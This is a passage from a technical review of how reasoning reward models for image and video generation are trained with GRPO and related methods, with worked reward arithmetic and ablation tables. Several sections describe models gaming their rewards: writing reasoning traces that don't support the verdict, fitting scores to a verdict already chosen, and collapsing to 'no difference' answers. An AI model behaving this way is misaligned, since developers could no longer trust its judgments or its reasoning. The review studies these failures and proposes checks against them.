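| StableReinforce without the advantage filter | 63.4 | 77.5 | 62.4 | 69.0 |
| StableReinforce | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 |

Either safeguard alone was enough to get a usable model, and both together worked best. Most of the difference is in the hallucination category. The benchmark's standard error is about 1.3 points, so the evidence is stronger for the early clip (4.6 points) than for the filter (3.0 points). If each version was trained only once, some of the difference could also be random variation between runs.

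### What the filter discards

In a batch of 256 with only two reward levels, the three-sigma filter removes every wrong response when there are 25 or fewer. With 26 wrong responses, each has an advantage of −2.97 and counts fully, but with 25, each would have an advantage of −3.04, so the filter sets them all to zero. So once more than about 90% of the batch is correct, the update reinforces correct responses but no longer penalizes wrong ones. On a very difficult batch, the filter instead removes the few correct responses, and the update only penalizes wrong ones.

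Some of the discarded responses count as mistakes only because the label is wrong. Limiting advantages to between −3 and 3 would keep the real mistakes and avoid the sudden jump at 90%, but it would also keep the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two options.

The filter has no effect on ordinary GRPO with eight responses, because no advantage in a group of n rewards can be larger than √(n − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. The filter's limit of 3 matters only for groups of more than ten. Neither UnifiedReward-Think nor VR-Thinker uses StableReinforce, and neither paper reports a collapse. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that Reinforce++ needed changes for their task, but not that GRPO would need the same ones.

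### Leaving out the standard deviation

A simpler way to avoid extreme advantages is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. Bay and Yearick show exactly what this changes when rewards have two levels one point apart. If k of G responses are right, the first GRPO update after sampling equals

√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction of the right responses − average direction of the wrong ones)

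where a response's direction is the change in the weights that would make it more likely. The first factor is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the update is proportional to the square of that factor:

| Right responses out of 8 | Factor with division | Factor without division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 or 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a group split seven to one has 66% of the influence of an evenly split group. Without the division, it has 44%. A wrong label on a clear pair tends to produce such a lopsided split, so leaving out the division would reduce the damage from that label.

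Removing the division would also slow learning on pairs that the model rarely judges correctly. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the success rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. But the simulation used a single adjustable number for each problem instead of a neural network, and all its answer keys were correct.

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) uses this version of GRPO to train a judge for generated images, edited images and mixed text-and-image answers. It samples 32 responses per pair, adds a second version of each with the two candidates swapped, and subtracts the mean of all 64 rewards. The format reward is worth up to 0.2 across 11 tags. If one of the 64 responses lacks one tag and the rewards are otherwise identical, its advantage is −0.018. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn this small penalty into −7.9.

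Kumar and colleagues also leave responses with an advantage between −0.01 and 0.01 out of the update. They skip any pair for which none of the 32 original responses is right, so that the format reward can't reinforce wrong answers there. The finished model scores 77.0% on MMRB2, a benchmark with 4,000 pairs, compared with 70–76% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Kumar and colleagues don't report a run with the division, so it isn't known whether leaving it out contributed to this result.

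Few other changes to GRPO in 2026 have been tried on reward models. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) extends GRPO for paired text data, but it changes the reward, adding the gap between a scoring model's ratings of the preferred response and the other one. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys a literature of more than 200 papers, but the changes it describes are for training image, video and other generators.

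One of those methods, SuperFlow, samples more responses for prompts whose rewards vary a lot and fewer for the rest. The same idea could save computation on pairs that a reward model already judges consistently.

### Published settings

The three projects from 2025 use the same learning rate but differ in most other respects:

| Setting | UnifiedReward-Think | VR-Thinker | R1-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
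| Algorithm | GRPO | GRPO with dynamic sampling | StableReinforce |
| Responses normalised together | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Drift penalty (β) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 at the start |
| GPUs | 64 H20 | 32 A800 | 4 H800 |

*DeepSeekMath* also used a learning rate of 0.000001, with 64 sampled responses per question and β = 0.04. MJ1's learning rate starts 50 times higher, at 0.00005, and falls to 0.0000001. MJ1 trains only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), which usually tolerates higher rates.

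R1-Reward needed 12 hours for five passes over its hard pairs. The GPU counts aren't a fair comparison of the algorithms, because the projects used different amounts of data and different numbers of images or frames per input.

Eight responses per pair are enough when the model is undecided. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight gives 93% of the update that a very large group would give when p, the probability of a correct judgment, is 0.5, but only 54% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Reaching 95% at those extremes would take 69 responses. If the model already judges a pair correctly 95% of the time, skipping the pair makes more sense than sampling 61 more responses.

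The papers don't compare learning rates or values of β on the same reward model, so the published settings are a reasonable starting point but may not be the best. A developer can catch many problems early by logging the share of groups with identical rewards, the largest probability ratio and the average response length. In R1-Reward's successful run, responses became about 15% shorter than the base model's, whereas in the failed Reinforce++ run they grew to the maximum length.

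## Catching reasoning that does not support the judgment

Stable training can still teach a model to write reasoning that has little to do with its verdicts, because the basic rules don't check the content of the reasoning trace. During R1-Reward's training, for example, the model could conclude in its trace that response 2 was better and then answer "1". If the label was 1, the update reinforced the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model may eventually treat the trace as irrelevant and fill it with repetition or noise.

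### Multiplying consistency by correctness

Their remedy is a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which checks whether the answer agrees with the trace. The reward becomes:

r = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term on the right is 1 if the response passes that check and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares this rule with a simpler one that adds the three terms, for responses in the right format:

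| Verdict | Trace | Multiplied (R1-Reward) | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Supports the verdict | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Right | Favours the other response | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Supports the verdict | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Favours the other response | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the rewards for consistency and correctness were added, a model could earn half of the maximum by giving a wrong verdict and a wrong argument that matches it, which is much easier than judging the pair correctly. Zhang and colleagues multiply the two instead, so a wrong verdict earns no reward for consistency.

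However, multiplication gives the model more incentive than addition to contradict a mistaken trace. Suppose the trace wrongly concludes that response 2 is better. Under multiplication, the model receives 0.5 for answering "2" and 1.5 for contradicting the trace and answering "1". Under addition, it receives 1.0 and 1.5. Both rules give a sound response the highest reward, but both still reward the model more for contradicting a mistaken trace than for following it.

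Training may continue to reinforce these contradictions. R1-Reward compares each reward with the average of its batch. If a share p of the responses are right, and a share c of those are consistent, the average is 0.5 + p(1 + 0.5c). A right but inconsistent response scores below this average only when p(1 + 0.5c) is greater than 1. With c = 0.9, the model has to be right more than 69% of the time, which is hard to achieve on pairs that Zhang and colleagues selected for being difficult.

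Removing the consistency reward reportedly caused significant hallucination and unstable evaluation results, but no figures were given. The reward could also slow learning. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that when a text model was trained on a combined reward for faithful reasoning and correct answers, the correctness part stopped improving. Developers should therefore log accuracy separately from the total reward.

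### What the checker can miss

R1-Reward's checker only compares a trace with the verdict that follows it. For the photograph of the kayaker, one answer says "yellow" and the other "red". In its trace, the model could choose "yellow" because that answer is longer, without mentioning the photograph. That verdict would be right and would follow from the trace, so the response would earn the full 2.0.

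The checker also makes mistakes. *AutoRubric* (2025) describes a manual review of 100 answers to visual reasoning questions, in which a similar checker found over 85% of the mismatches and was right in over 90% of the cases it flagged. The first figure counts only answers with a mismatch, so if there were only ten of those, it would rest on ten cases. R1-Reward's checker may do worse because it is a 7B model, and because R1-Reward was trained from that same model, so the two could miss the same things.

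A developer could also ask the checker to judge whether the trace is true, but a well-written trace can mislead it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 28.6% with a reasoning trace attached. They also rejected fewer correct answers (11.7%, down from 23.3%), so the traces made them more lenient without clearly changing how well they told right from wrong. For Qwen3-VL-8B, about the size of R1-Reward's checker, rejection of wrong answers fell from 40.6% to 12.5%.

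Telling the judge in the prompt to be conservative helped on average, and so did telling it to answer the question itself before judging. The effects varied a lot between models. The conservative instruction raised rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1.0 for InternVL3.5-8B, so a developer would have to test it on their own judge.

More accurate perception wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that answer a direct question about an image correctly, then accept a response that contradicts what they perceived. In MJ1, Kumar and colleagues try to prevent this by fixing the order of the reasoning trace. The model first describes the images, then splits each response into claims and marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the description. It evaluates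 and scores the responses only after these steps. This order keeps the visual evidence in the text, where the model can refer to it after its attention to the image has faded. But the model checks the claims against its own description, so an error there affects every later step.

### Scores that fit a verdict already reached

Wang and colleagues argue that UnifiedReward-Think does not need a separate checker. They acknowledge that models often write plausible reasoning and then answer from a shortcut. But their model reaches its verdict by adding up its dimension scores, so a correct verdict should come from coherent reasoning, and checking the verdict should implicitly check the reasoning.

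That would follow if the scores always came first. But if a model is already going to choose image A, it can write any scores that give A the higher total. For the bicycle pair, it could give A 9 for following the prompt and 4 for visual quality, and B 5 and 7, so A wins 13 to 12. It could also give A 8 and 8, and B 6 and 7, so A wins 16 to 13. In the second set, A has the higher score for visual quality despite its bent wheel. Both responses earn the full reward. The reward doesn't include a check of the addition either, so a model could give A the higher total and then choose B.

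UnifiedReward-Think's own results also weaken the argument. When Wang and colleagues had the trained model answer without writing a trace, its accuracy barely changed:

| Benchmark, ties excluded | With trace | Without trace |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, images | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| GenAI-Bench, videos | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 80.5% | 79.9% |

They see this as a sign that the model has internalised the reasoning. It also means that the model can reach most of its correct verdicts without the written scores, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the scores produced it. The average accuracies don't show whether the two modes reach the same verdicts, because each could be right about different pairs. On GenAI-Bench images, the two modes could agree on anywhere from 44% to 99% of pairs given these accuracies. Comparing the verdicts pair by pair would show how often they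 agree and requires no new annotations.

### A model that learned to answer "no difference"

*AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model for video aesthetics whose reasoning traces a program can check for consistency. Experts compared pairs of videos on three dimensions: visual aesthetics (colour and lighting), visual fidelity (physics, stability and sharpness) and visual plausibility (camera work and richness of detail). The dimensions are divided into 15 criteria, and for each one the model writes what the prompt requires and how each video does, then scores the pair 1 if video A is better, −1 if B is better and 0 if there is no difference. The sum of the scores within a dimension determines the judgment on that dimension.

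The cold start produced a clear case of reasoning written to fit a verdict. Han and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the experts' labels and brief reasons, and asked it to expand them into full traces. The experts had marked down one video's colours, and Gemini explained this by describing severe colour artifacts, although the video looked normal. Han and colleagues then sampled four traces per pair and chose among the four versions of each criterion, favouring wording close to the average while requiring the scores to add up to the expert label. This removes unusual claims, but an invented claim that appears in all four traces would survive.

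In the GRPO training data, 78.23% of the labels for visual plausibility were ties, and the model's answers on that dimension collapsed towards 0. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that video B had richer detail, then scored the difference as 0.

The accuracy reward made answering "no difference" a sensible strategy. If the other labels are divided evenly, each video wins about 10.9% of the time. Choosing A then has a higher expected reward than calling a tie only if what the model sees is at least 7.2 times as likely when A is better as when the two are tied. Han and colleagues had also given plausibility half the total weight in the accuracy reward because the model was weak on it, which made each correct "no difference" more valuable. Once every response in a group says "no difference", the plausibility reward no longer corrects the habit.

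Their reward includes a consistency term with two checks for each dimension:

- The criterion scores must add up to the conclusion in the trace's summary of that dimension.
- The conclusion must match the label in the final answer.

A dimension counts as consistent only if it passes both checks. This doesn't require a second model's judgment, but it wouldn't have prevented the collapse, because a row of zeros adds up to "no difference" and passes. The program reads only the scores, so it also misses the contradiction in the example, where the text describes a difference and the score shows none. Unlike R1-Reward, *AesRM* adds the consistency term to the accuracy reward, so even a wrong answer can receive the consistency reward.

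To stop the collapse, Han and colleagues changed another reward term, the process reward, which measures how similar the model's text for each criterion is to Gemini's. Originally it counted only criteria on which both gave the same score. Now, if Gemini reports a difference and the model reports one in the opposite direction, the similarity counts for half. A model that detects a difference but picks its direction at random therefore gets 75% of the usual similarity reward on average, up from 50%, while a score of 0 still gets nothing. This encourages the model to choose a direction, but it also rewards some claims that point the wrong way. Han and colleagues report higher accuracy on pairs with a real difference in plausibility.

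The ablation is less clear. These are percentages of correct judgments on their benchmark of 2,639 pairs:

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Better video overall | Aesthetics | Fidelity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (InternVL3.5) | 59.7 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 42.7 |
| Cold start and GRPO | 65.5 | 65.1 | 85.3 | 44.3 |
| Traces combined from four samples | 66.6 | 66.6 | 84.3 | 44.0 |
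| Process reward | 67.0 | 66.8 | 84.7 | 44.7 |
| Earlier training on basic visual concepts | 69.4 | 66.3 | 85.2 | 43.1 |

No row isolates the consistency reward, so its contribution is unknown. Accuracy on plausibility stayed between 43% and 45% throughout, which is no clear improvement given a standard error of about one point. If ties were as common in the benchmark as in the training data, a model that always answered "no difference" would score 78%. Either the benchmark has far fewer ties or the trained model now misses many of them, but the paper doesn't report the benchmark's share of ties. The rise in fidelity accuracy from 58% to 85% also calls for caution, because if most fidelity labels are ties, a model could produce that rise by learning to answer "no difference" more often.

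### Changing the trace or the image

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer. Neither R1-Reward's checker nor *AesRM*'s arithmetic can establish faithfulness, because a justification written after the decision can still be consistent with it. A more direct test is to change something the verdict supposedly depends on and see whether the verdict changes.

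*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which researchers cut traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased the text. For a reward model, a developer could change "image A follows the prompt better" to "image B follows the prompt better" in a trace and let the model continue from there. If the verdict doesn't change, the model probably isn't relying on that sentence, but it may instead have used the images to correct the mistake. The continuation may show which happened, since a correction should appear in the text. The papers on R1-Reward, UnifiedReward-Think and *AesRM* don't report a test like this.

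There is more evidence on changing the image. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 multimodal models score answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black one or an unrelated one. They measured how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall:

deviation = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

A rise in score counts as zero. The average was 0.287 for a black image and 0.516 for an unrelated one. At those rates, an answer that originally scored 8 would score about 6 with the black image and about 4.4 with the unrelated one.

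Deviation for a black image varied widely between models, from 0.912 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.141 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which R1-Reward used as both its starting model and its checker. At 0.141, a score of 8 would fall only to about 7. Models that reasoned before scoring usually did better, but Qwen3-VL-8B did worse with reasoning (0.177) than without (0.336). Training a model specifically as a judge didn't solve the problem either. LLaVA-Critic-7B had a deviation of 0.238, and its 72B version only 0.147.

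These models scored one answer at a time, and a model that scores single answers too generously might still rank a pair correctly. Cai and colleagues found that judges do make some use of the image. When they blanked the images for 11 judges under four conditions, the judges got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition.

### Comparing traces with human reasons

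A developer can compare the trace with a person's own explanation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* does this for text, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how similar judges' critiques are to human ones. When judges chose the wrong response, their critique was almost always flawed too, so a wrong verdict is good evidence of bad reasoning. But judges also often chose the right response and wrote a flawed critique, a mismatch that was very rare in mathematics. A right verdict is therefore not good evidence of sound reasoning, although UnifiedReward-Think's argument requires it to be. The measure is somewhat harsh, because a valid reason that the annotator didn't mention can lower the similarity.

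*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turns this comparison into a reward, again for text. The model lists its reasons in order, and the rationale reward is their average precision against the human reasons. If the annotator gave two reasons and the model's first and third reasons match them, precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the rationale reward is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. If the model's second and third reasons match instead, it is (0.5 + 0.67)/2 = 0.58. The final reward equals this value if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right verdict with no matching reasons also gets 0, whereas R1-Reward gives 1.5 to a right verdict that its own trace contradicts.

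This rule needs human reasons for every training pair. *AesRM* had experts write brief reasons but used them only to guide Gemini's traces. A natural next experiment would be to reward the model for finding the experts' reasons itself. A few hundred human ratings of the finished traces would also be enough for a first estimate of how often a correct verdict comes with a false observation.

### Checks to run on a trained model

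The quickest check is to count the model's answers separately for each dimension and each label. Suppose a test set has 1,000 plausibility labels with roughly *AesRM*'s share of ties, and the model answers as follows:

| Human label | Model: video 1 | Model: tie | Model: video 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 (110 pairs) | 12 | 90 | 8 |
| Tie (780 pairs) | 35 | 710 | 35 |
| Video 2 (110 pairs) | 8 | 90 | 12 |

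Overall accuracy is 73%, but the model is right on 91% of the ties and only 11% of the pairs with a winner. Its average accuracy over the three labels is 38%, barely above the 33% that a model would get by always answering "tie". Measuring accuracy for each label at regular intervals during GRPO would show a collapse early enough to rebalance the data.

The next check is to run every pair in both orders. On *AesRM*'s benchmark, the version that writes traces preferred the same position after a swap on 21.1% of pairs, compared with 16.4% for the version that gives only verdicts, so reasoning didn't protect it from position bias. A model that always answers "tie" will pass this check, so the swap results need to be read alongside the answer counts. Some of the traces are worth reading too. For example, a complaint about a dog's legs sliding in video 1 should appear under video 2 after the swap.

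Replacing the images with uniform grey ones of the same number, order and size, as *ASTERISM* (2026) does, removes only their content and so tests whether the model uses it. When the model compares two answers about a photograph, the remaining accuracy shows how well it can judge from the text alone. If accuracy falls only from 73% to 65%, the photograph contributes eight points. When the model compares two generated images and both are greyed out, it should call a tie or, if it has to choose, show no preference for either position. If its reasoning still describes a visual detail, such as a bent wheel, the model has made that detail up.

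A final check is to measure how often the trace and the verdict agree. If the trace contains scores, a program can add them up and compare the totals with the verdict. Otherwise a text model can do the comparison, as in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), where Qwen3-32B reads the question, the trace and the answer, and decides whether the trace matches the answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) subtracts the share of responses that are correct but inconsistent from accuracy, so a model with 73% accuracy and 6% such responses would score 67%. The checker should be a different model from any that supplied the reward in training, because the reward model may have learned to satisfy that one. Someone should also read a sample of the responses that the checker passed, since any inconsistencies it missed will be among them.

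## Choosing between a written verdict and a separate score

Most of the reasoning reward models described so far give their judgment in words, and a program reads it from the end of the response. A developer can instead take the judgment from the probability of a word, or from a scoring layer that reads the finished trace. The form of the output affects how the model expresses ties and small differences, and how much work it takes to rank many items:

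| Output | How a tie arises | Work to rank 24 images | Small differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict on a pair | The model writes "tie" | 276 comparisons | Direct comparison, but no size |
| Written score for one item | Two items get the same score | 24 evaluations | Limited by the steps of the scale |
| Probability of a chosen word | The gap is below a threshold | 24 evaluations | Any size |
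| Scoring layer that reads the trace | The gap is below a threshold | 24 evaluations | Any size |

Ranking G items by comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons. Bai and colleagues generate 24 images per prompt in some of their generator training, which would require 276 comparisons, or 552 if the model judges every pair in both orders. Comparing each image with a fixed reference image takes only 24, but the results depend on the reference.

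### Comparing two items or scoring each alone

Models usually judge better when they compare two items directly than when they score each one separately. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the same models both ways in *GenArena*. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no special training as a judge, agreed with people on 60.5% of GenAI-Bench's image pairs when it compared the images directly, and on 49.1% when it scored them separately. On a set of edited images, the figures were 83.7% and 58.3%. Tied scores may explain part of the gap.

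The advantage was smaller for a version of UnifiedReward, which had already been trained as a reward model. Comparing pairs raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 67.0% on the generated images and from 73.6% to 78.8% on VideoGen-RewardBench, but lowered it from 75.0% to 73.3% on the edited images. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), the best pairwise judge was also better than every single-item version at picking the preferred video. Single-item scores were still useful for estimating a video's quality, and their rank correlation with human ratings reached 0.655.

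Pairwise verdicts can change when the items swap places. Bai and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave contradictory verdicts on 44.1% of edited-image pairs after a swap, compared with 25.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each model was right on about 71% of the pairs it judged consistently, so the larger model's advantage came from fewer contradictions. Scoring one item at a time removes position bias, but the scores vary between runs. Li and colleagues measured agreement across five runs on GenAI-Bench at 0.73 for single-item scoring and 0.86 for pairs, where 1 is perfect.

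Li and colleagues also found that Qwen3-VL-8B called ties too often. It did so on nearly 40% of the pairs where people saw a winner, and its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9%. When they removed the tie option, accuracy rose to 83.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, the model chose the right winner for about three quarters of the pairs it had previously called ties. They therefore show each pair in both orders, force a choice each time, and record a tie when the two verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments, and the finding may not apply to a model trained on human tie labels.

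With separate scores, a developer can set the tie threshold after training and choose a different one for each dimension.

### Written scores in VideoScore2

In *VideoScore2*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a reasoning trace and then give three scores from 1 to 5, for visual quality, text alignment, and physical and common-sense consistency. The last score covers sudden changes, distortions and events that defy everyday physics.

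Annotators gave scores and short comments for 27,168 videos. Claude Sonnet 4 expanded the comments into reasoning traces without seeing the human scores, and gave its own scores. In a sample of 14,853 scores, it matched the human exactly 32% of the time and was one point away another 52%. He and colleagues kept the human score when the two were at most one point apart, averaged them when they were two points apart, and asked Claude to try again when the gap was larger. GPT-5-mini then edited the traces to fit the final scores, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". The model therefore learned partly from reasons that had been edited to fit a score. Similarly, *AesRM*'s first traces exaggerated defects to fit a label.

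Training began with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these traces, followed by about 300 steps of GRPO. The accuracy reward gives partial credit for near misses. If the human scores are 4, 3 and 2, it works like this:

| Model's scores | Reward |
|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 1.0 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.7 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.4 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.1 |
| 4, 3, 4 | 0 |

A single error of two points cancels the whole reward, so a response with two exact scores can earn less than one that is wrong on all three. The rule also rewards hedging. If the model has two dimensions right and assigns equal probability to 2 and 4 for the third, either guess earns 0.5 on average, while 3 always earns 0.7. A model trained this way may bunch its scores in the middle of the scale, which makes it harder to separate two similar videos.

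On 500 held-out videos, VideoScore2 matched the human score exactly 44.4% of the time and came within one point 90.8% of the time. The best earlier model reached 38.4% and 86.8%. Exact accuracy on physical consistency barely improved, from 38.9% to 39.1%. VideoScore2 also had the highest average over four outside benchmarks but came first on only one. On VideoGen-RewardBench, with ties included, it scored 51.5%, while the scoring-layer model that Liu and colleagues trained on VideoGen-Reward scored 59.7%.

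After supervised training alone, the version with reasoning traces matched human scores more often than the version without them (39.8% against 32.2%). However, it was worse at choosing between videos on VideoGen-RewardBench (50.8% against 54.7%).

VideoScore2's reward requires human ratings. Bai and colleagues instead use preference pairs to train a model that scores each image separately, sampling eight responses per image. Their first reward grew with the score gap, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. Their final rule gives a response about the preferred image 1 point if its score exceeds the other image's average by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. A response about the other image earns its point by scoring below the preferred image's average by the same margin. If the other image averages 6 out of 10 and the margin is half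 a point, scores of 6.6 and 9.5 for the preferred image earn the same reward, so the rule doesn't encourage extreme scores.

Their finished model gave equal scores to 20.7% of the generated-image pairs in MMRB2, compared with 56.6% for the untrained model. Its accuracy there was 67.9% excluding ties and 63.9% counting each tie as half right. Excluding ties can therefore make published accuracies for written scores higher than they would be if the model had to decide every pair.

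### Using a word's probability as the score

A model can answer "yes" for both a barely acceptable image and an excellent one, but the probability it assigns to "yes" can still differ between them. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the model a prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and ask whether image 2 is better than image 1. The score is the probability that the next word is "yes". Another version judges one image at a time.

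Wu and colleagues trained their reward model on reasons from a stronger model, but when they use it to train a generator, it answers before it explains. The reasons therefore can't influence the score, and the developer doesn't have to wait for them. Training on reasons still seemed to help. An image generator trained with the reward model rose from 81.6 to 83.6 on a human-rated measure of how well images match their prompts.

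They also compared the forms of output by training generators with them:

| Reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream-3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes", one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes", compared with a reference | 73.0 | 81.6 |

The scoring layer and the single-image probability are less than a point apart, and neither uses a reasoning trace before scoring. Adding a reference image helped more on both generators, but the result depended on its quality. Seedream scored 83.6 with the two best of 16 sampled images as references and 80.6 with the two worst.

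The same method works with a rating scale. *PosterReward* (2026) describes scores based on the probabilities of predefined categories as a more flexible alternative to generating a score directly. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, use the expected value over the scores 1 to 5:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

If the model gives a 60% chance to 4 and 40% to 5, the expected score is 4.4. *VideoScore2* prints a different formula, which multiplies the most likely score by its probability. The same image would then get 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, while one with a 90% chance of 3 and a 10% chance of 2 would get 2.7 and wrongly rank higher. The expected value avoids this error, so it is the better choice for an implementation. Even so, He and colleagues found that their adjusted scores did much better than whole numbers on one preference benchmark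 (50.6% against 30.2%), probably because the adjustment broke many ties.

The probabilities of the score tokens are less informative after a long reasoning trace. Once the model has written that a video deserves a 4, it may give the token "4" a probability of 99%, and the score is again almost a whole number. Averaging over several traces would restore some of the detail.

Xu and colleagues also prefer absolute human ratings to preference pairs as training data, because images from a generator trained with the ratings looked better. They support this only with example images, and their annotators followed different instructions for the two datasets. Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for video when they measured accuracy on held-out preferences, so the question remains open.

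### DeScore's objections to written scores

*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should write its reasoning but not its final score. In the paper's video reward model, DeScore, a separate layer reads the reasoning and produces the score.

One of their objections is that score tokens carry no order. In ordinary next-word training, writing 4 when the label is 5 gets about the same penalty as writing 1. GRPO can make a wrong score less likely, but its update doesn't specify whether the score should go up or down. The Bradley-Terry loss does, because it pushes the preferred video's score up and the other's down with a strength of 1 − σ(gap). That strength is 0.88 when the preferred video is two points behind, 0.5 when they are level and 0.12 when it is two points ahead. VideoScore2 partly answers the objection by giving more credit to closer scores. The objection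 doesn't apply to a verdict such as "video 1", which has no numerical order.

They also object to GRPO's single reward for the whole response, because it doesn't show whether the trace or the score was at fault.

DeScore's remaining objection is that the gradients are noisy. In its derivation, the variance of a response's gradient grows at least in proportion to the response's length T. Given the tokens so far, each new token's contribution averages zero, so the covariances between tokens are zero and the tokens' variances add up. But the derivation treats the advantage as independent of the tokens, and it omits GRPO's division by response length, which DeScore's formula includes. With that division, the variance would tend to fall as responses get longer. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because if all tokens contribute equally, the combined noise from a 400-token trace is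 about 20 times as large as the contribution of the one token that gives the score.

### How DeScore separates the two

DeScore starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and judges one video at a time:

1. The model writes what the prompt requires and what the video shows. It then gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five aspects (subject, dynamics, camera, environment and style), or marks an aspect as not applicable.
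2. The program adds a special query token after the trace. Its representation is learned during training, and it can draw on the video, the prompt and the trace.
3. A regression layer converts the model's internal state at that token into a single number.

The training data is 22,000 pairs of videos that annotators compared on how well they match the prompt. In the cold start, Wang and colleagues train the model and the new layer with the Bradley-Terry loss on traces written in advance. To keep the layer from copying the trace's conclusion, they randomly remove the trace from some examples, so it has to score those from the video and prompt alone.

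The next stage trains the trace and the score with different losses. The model writes eight traces for each video, and GRPO rewards them for correct format, accurate points on the five aspects, and length. The reference points appear to come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose traces Wang and colleagues kept only when the implied preference matched the human label. Meanwhile, the Bradley-Terry loss trains the final scores, pairing each trace for the preferred video with one for the other video:

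total loss = GRPO loss + 0.005 × Bradley-Terry loss

The length reward rises in steps from 0 for traces shorter than 500 to its maximum at 2,000. Wang and colleagues write that it discourages excessive length, but the formula has no penalty for long traces, and it encourages the long responses that they warn against in their argument about noise.

The GRPO reward depends on the points for each aspect, not on whether the final number ranks the videos correctly. A trace can therefore receive a high reward without helping the scoring layer, and a false description can carry no penalty if the points match.

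### What the ablation supports

Wang and colleagues compared several versions on two benchmarks. VideoGen-Bench is their name for VideoGen-RewardBench, and the figures leave out ties:

| Version | VideoGen-Bench | GenAI-Bench videos |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer, no trace, cold start only | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| With trace, no masking, cold start only | 65.4% | 63.6% |
| With trace and masking, cold start only | 67.2% | 68.5% |
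| Written verdict, supervised training and GRPO | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| Separate score, cold start and GRPO alone | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Separate score, GRPO and Bradley-Terry loss, no cold start | 74.1% | 74.8% |
| Full DeScore | 76.8% | 76.5% |

The full method beats the written verdict by 5.6 points on VideoGen-Bench, even though the written version compared both videos directly and received extra data for GRPO. The written version's lower accuracy can't be due to unordered score tokens, because it wrote a verdict on a pair instead of scores, so the experiment doesn't test that objection.

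The result for GRPO alone is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that the traces improved while the scoring layer, without its own loss, stopped fitting them. That would explain why accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.8% on VideoGen-Bench. But the same training raised accuracy from 68.5% to 75.4% on GenAI-Bench. Adding the Bradley-Terry loss gained only another 1.1 points there, much less than on VideoGen-Bench.

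Comparing full DeScore with the model without a trace, which reached 58.9%, also makes reasoning look more valuable than the experiment can show, because full DeScore had a second stage of training and the other model had only the cold start. The fairest comparison is between models that had only the cold start, where adding a trace gained 6.5 points. VideoAlign, a scoring model without traces that learned from many more pairs, reached 72.2% in the same evaluation.

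All of these comparisons come from DeScore's developers and test only alignment with the prompt. The training labels cover alignment, and Wang and colleagues used only the text-alignment labels in VideoGen-Bench. They acknowledge that DeScore may miss implausible motion and visual artifacts. In the frisbee example, it might correctly prefer the video with the frisbee, but there is little reason to trust its assessment of the dog's sliding legs.

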